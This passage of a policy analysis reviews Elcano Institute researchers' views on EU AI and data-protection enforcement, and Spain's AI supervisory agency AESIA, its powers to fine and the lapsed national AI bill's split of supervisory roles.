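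The comparison with Britain is useful because the legal text is nearly the same, but Arnal overstates it. She refers to "approval by UK authorities", but also reports that the British regulator gave no approval and left Meta to show that it was complying. Meta began training on European users' posts in May 2025, about eight months after its British announcement. A delay of that length is a significant disadvantage in AI, but one company's delay does not show how much the GDPR has slowed European AI as a whole.

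G'sell (2025), in *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation*, instead attributes the divergent enforcement to the GDPR itself, arguing that its provisions on lawful processing, accuracy and erasure are difficult or even impossible to apply to AI. Arnal also calls many of the provisions vague. If G'sell is right, a stronger board would produce quicker and more uniform answers, but the rules would still fit AI badly.

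A Stanford Law School paper, *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence*, supports Arnal's point about the fragmentation and predicts that it will affect the AI Act too. It also finds that GDPR enforcement has been a weak deterrent, a problem Arnal discusses less.

Lawmakers have since moved the AI Act some way towards the centralisation that Arnal wants for data protection. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office is generally the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of those inside very large platforms and search engines.

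### More rules or better enforcement?

Arnal returned to regulation in the 2026 report on a European "third way" in AI, which she wrote with Manuel Bedia and German Rigau for the Pablo Iglesias Foundation. It is not an Elcano publication either, although it reuses material from an article she wrote for the institute in 2025. She and her co-authors think the main danger is that AI is concentrated in a few companies. Microsoft, Amazon and Google each sell cloud computing, have a stake in leading models and control the products through which customers reach them. The three propose testing whether a newcomer can get computing power, reach customers and let those customers switch supplier at a reasonable cost.

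The researchers reject the idea that less regulation would by itself produce more innovation. They want rigorous enforcement of the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, along with new tools for competition authorities, which they think acted too late against the big platforms 20 years ago. In their introduction, they say the Omnibus was approved in December, when it was still only a proposal, and they describe its nudification ban as postponed, although the ban was new.

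Arnal and Oliver Llorente reach different conclusions but share several criticisms. They object to vague legal terms that authorities can interpret differently, see problems in how EU digital laws fit together, and think the Omnibus damaged the EU's credibility. Oliver Llorente writes of reputational damage, while Arnal and her co-authors see a Commission without a clear strategy. The foundation's report also addresses a gap on corporate power that Oliver Llorente found in the AI Act, mainly as a matter for competition policy.

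Elcano's researchers differ on what to do first. Oliver Llorente would extend the AI Act to more risks. In 2025 Arnal complained that the EU's "profuse regulatory activity" already made innovation very difficult, and she wanted authorities to apply existing law faster and more consistently. The nudification ban partly supports both views. The Act needed a new rule, but Tech Policy Press's *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* calls enforcement the real challenge, because it depends on coordination between national authorities, the AI Office and the Commission.

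They also differ on the Brussels Effect. Oliver Llorente wants the EU to stop presenting the Act as a ready-made global blueprint. Bedia and Arnal still expect the single market of more than 450 million people to spread European standards abroad through demands for interoperability, data portability and transparency. Their argument relies on companies' need to sell in Europe, which Oliver Llorente's argument about governments largely does not address.

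## What do they say about Spain's AI policy and its supervisory agency?

Elcano's researchers have written far less about Spain's AI policy than about that of the EU, the US and China. The institute appears to have published no paper devoted to AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. The most detailed plan for Spain, which Jorge Ricart proposed in 2021, concerns diplomacy.

### A foreign policy for technology

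Jorge Ricart (2021), in *Hacia una nueva línea de acción exterior tecnológica en España y Europa*, argued that Spain should make technology a separate branch of foreign policy. Most governments dealt with it case by case, as one aspect of traditional diplomacy. She thought the EU had a similar weakness. It wrote rules for large technology companies and argued for an open internet in international forums, but it had no strategy for promoting its approach abroad. Meanwhile, Chinese companies were winning contracts such as Huawei's $172.5 million smart-city project in Kenya. The EU made only about 10% of the world's advanced data-processing components.

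She wanted Spain to begin with a long-term strategy that would survive changes of government, drawn up with ministries, regions and companies. The State Secretariat for Global Spain, the part of the foreign ministry that looked after the country's image, would lead the work. At EU level, she proposed a similar strategy and a special representative for global digital affairs.

Her most specific proposal was a technology ambassador. Spain already had an ambassador for cybersecurity and hybrid threats, but she thought that job too narrow to cover subjects such as digital taxation, data ethics and human rights online. Denmark had appointed the first technology ambassador in 2017, with offices in Copenhagen, Beijing and Silicon Valley. The Spanish ambassador would have a large team and pay particular attention to Latin America and the Sahel. The ambassador would work closely with companies, so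 she wanted ethics rules that still applied after the ambassador left the post.

Spain took up part of the plan in the National Strategy on Technology and Global Order, which Jorge Ricart helped to prepare. Her paper already mentions such a strategy as a possibility, so the idea may not have been hers. She had wanted a policy that would outlast electoral cycles, but within months, in the summer of 2021, a new foreign minister abolished the secretariat she had chosen to lead the work. The EU governments' 2022 framework for digital diplomacy came closer to what she had asked of Brussels.

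The paper gives a better account of why someone should be in charge than of what that person should do first. It lists AI, 5G, satellites, submarine cables and cryptocurrencies as subjects for the new diplomacy, without ranking them or estimating what the work would cost. It also includes little on how Spain should supervise AI at home, a task the government soon gave to a new agency.

### AESIA and its ministry

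Spain created AESIA before the EU had finished the law the agency was to enforce. The government approved the agency's statute in August 2023, a year before the AI Act entered into force. *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (BOE, 2023), which approved the statute, refers to the Act as a proposal.

The agency took some time to start work. It had a governing council by December 2023, according to esmartcity.es (2023), but no permanent director until June 2024. The council then chose Ignasi Belda from 106 candidates, according to the Ministry for Digital Transformation's *The Governing Council of AESIA appoints Ignasi Belda as Director-General* (2024). Staff began working in A Coruña in February 2025, as esmartcity.es (2025) reported, but in the Casa de Veeduría rather than La Terraza, the agency's seat under its statute. The agency was in La Terraza by September 2026, according to Código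 Cero's *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania* (2026).

AESIA has its own legal personality and its statute provides for technical independence, but the digital ministry controls its governing council. The secretary of state for digitalisation and AI chairs the council, and four of the other eight members represent the same ministry. The finance and industry ministries have one seat each, and AESIA's director and an outside expert hold the other two. The council decides by majority, and the chair has the casting vote and also nominates the director. Until parliament approves a budget for the agency, the ministry pays its costs.

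AESIA supervises the government's own use of AI, and its statute lets it issue binding reports on whether public bodies may start or continue using a system. The AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially, which is harder when a ministry holds most of the votes. The statute also tasks AESIA with promoting the AI market. The same department designs the agency's voluntary quality seal, proposes prizes for organisations that earn it, and investigates companies for breaking the rules.

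The current director, Alberto Gago, also comes from the ministry. He took over on 7 January 2026, according to BOE's *Resolución de 24 de diciembre de 2025* (2026), after Belda left at his own request. Gago had advised the secretary of state for four years, helped set up AESIA and taken part in the AI Act negotiations. He knows the law well, but he now has to supervise systems that his former colleagues buy and use.

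Most of the agency's known work so far consists of advice. By December 2025 it had received more than 500 enquiries from the public and joined about twenty EU working groups, and it expected to have 55 employees by the end of March 2026, according to AESIA (2025). In September 2026 it hosted officials from Poland and Lithuania to advise them on applying the Act. The visit was part of an EU project to help Poland, Lithuania and Spain itself implement the Act better.

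Spain was also early to set up a regulatory sandbox, where companies test AI systems under official supervision and learn how to comply before they sell them. A royal decree set the rules in November 2023, and the government chose twelve projects in April 2025. The secretary of state's office ran this first sandbox with AESIA's help, and AESIA now publishes guides to help companies comply with the Act. A sandbox of twelve projects is too small to show how the Act will work across the economy, though it can show which requirements companies struggle to understand.

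### Can AESIA fine anyone?

AESIA very probably cannot yet issue fines under the AI Act, though some press reports suggest that it can. El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) reported in September that the agency had held full power to impose fines since August 2025. The Act's chapter on penalties began to apply that month, but it requires each member state to write its own penalty rules.

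Spain has not done so. When the cabinet approved a national AI bill on 26 May 2026, the digital ministry explained that under Spanish law an authority can punish someone only if a law passed by parliament defines the offences, the penalties and the procedure (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana*, 2026). AESIA's statute mentions sanctions several times, but it is a royal decree, which ranks below a law, and it defines no offences.

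The bill would have filled the gap. It kept the AI Act's maximum fines for the most serious offences and capped fines for minor ones at €500,000 or 0.5% of turnover, with reductions for companies that paid promptly or corrected the fault. It went beyond the Act by requiring an inventory of the AI systems that the state uses in administrative procedures, even those that are not high-risk. AESIA would also have run the national sandbox that the Act requires.

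Congress sent the AI bill to the economy committee on 8 June and set a deadline of 30 June for amendments, according to Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026). Its documentation department was still issuing background material on the bill in August. Parliament was then dissolved for an election on 29 November, and every pending bill lapsed, 89 from the government and 220 from other sponsors, according to Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026). The AI bill was almost certainly one of them. To become law, it would have to be introduced again in the new parliament and, as an organic law, win an absolute majority in Congress.

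The delay is awkward for a government that presents Spain as a leader in regulating AI. The ministry credits Spain, with French support, for the EU's nudification ban, but when the ban took effect AESIA probably had no legal basis for fining a company that broke it. The agency can still inspect systems and propose corrective measures under its statute. The Commission's AI Office can also act where the Digital Omnibus makes it the supervisor, but Spanish authorities would normally supervise a small Spanish company selling a nudification app.

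Arnal's view that Europe should improve enforcement before it writes more rules only partly fits Spain, because the Spanish agency had a director and a building but still needed another law before it could impose penalties.

### One law, several supervisors

The bill divided supervision between AESIA and other authorities based on expertise and, in sensitive areas such as border control and justice, on how independent the Act requires the authority to be.

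| Authority | What it would supervise under the bill |
|---|---|
| AESIA | High-risk uses not given to another body, such as employment and education |
| AEPD, the data protection agency | Border management, biometric identification and biometric categorisation |
| CGPJ, the governing body of the judiciary | AI used in the justice system |
| Bank of Spain, securities regulator and insurance directorate | AI in their parts of the financial sector |
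| Existing product-safety authorities | AI in machinery, toys, vehicles and medical devices |

AESIA would be the contact point for the whole system and could temporarily take over from a product-safety authority that reported it lacked resources.

Other member states have divided the work differently. Italy's 2025 AI law gave the main roles to two existing government agencies, one for digital administration and one for cybersecurity. Ireland started with 15 existing authorities. Spain built a new agency first and then planned to share the work with older ones. This gives it a specialist body, but also more to settle about which agency is responsible for what.

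Those boundaries could produce the kind of conflicting interpretations that Arnal found among data protection authorities. This is an inference from Arnal's article, not a position Elcano has published. In biometrics, for example, the Act's list of high-risk uses covers systems that identify people, categorise them or recognise their emotions. The bill's preamble assigns identification and categorisation to the AEPD and the rest to AESIA. Under that wording, a shop camera system that identified customers and also recognised their emotions might have two supervisors, each interpreting the same duties on data quality and human oversight. Hiring software could raise a similar problem, because AESIA's statute preserves the role of the labour inspectorate.

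The authorities already disagreed about their roles. Lorenzo Cotino, the head of the AEPD, worried that the bill did not give his agency enough of a role, according to El HuffPost's *Lorenzo Cotino (AEPD): 'No llegamos tan lejos como China o EEUU'* (2026). The government's slides, La Moncloa's *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026), describe AESIA as the "árbitro" (referee). But a referee needs the power to overrule other authorities' interpretations, which neither a contact point nor a temporary stand-in has.

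The Act partly addresses differences between countries. If one national authority restricts an AI system and another objects, the Commission decides whether the restriction was justified. But this procedure begins only when an authority restricts a system, so it does little about weak enforcement or about two agencies that give companies different advice. Companies that dislike one country's interpretation of the Act may also prefer to launch their products elsewhere.

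The problem should still be smaller than in data protection, because the Commission supervises the general-purpose models on which many products depend. For example, the AI Office would handle a dispute about the safety of Meta's models, although data protection authorities would still handle one about training them on users' posts. The risk of inconsistency is greatest in high-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit, where national authorities will do most of the supervision once the duties apply in December 2027.

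Spain therefore has about a year to pass a law and settle who supervises what. Elcano could contribute, since Arnal has studied this kind of problem. But she sits on the board of the Bank of Spain, which the bill would make one of the supervisors, so she would need to declare that position.
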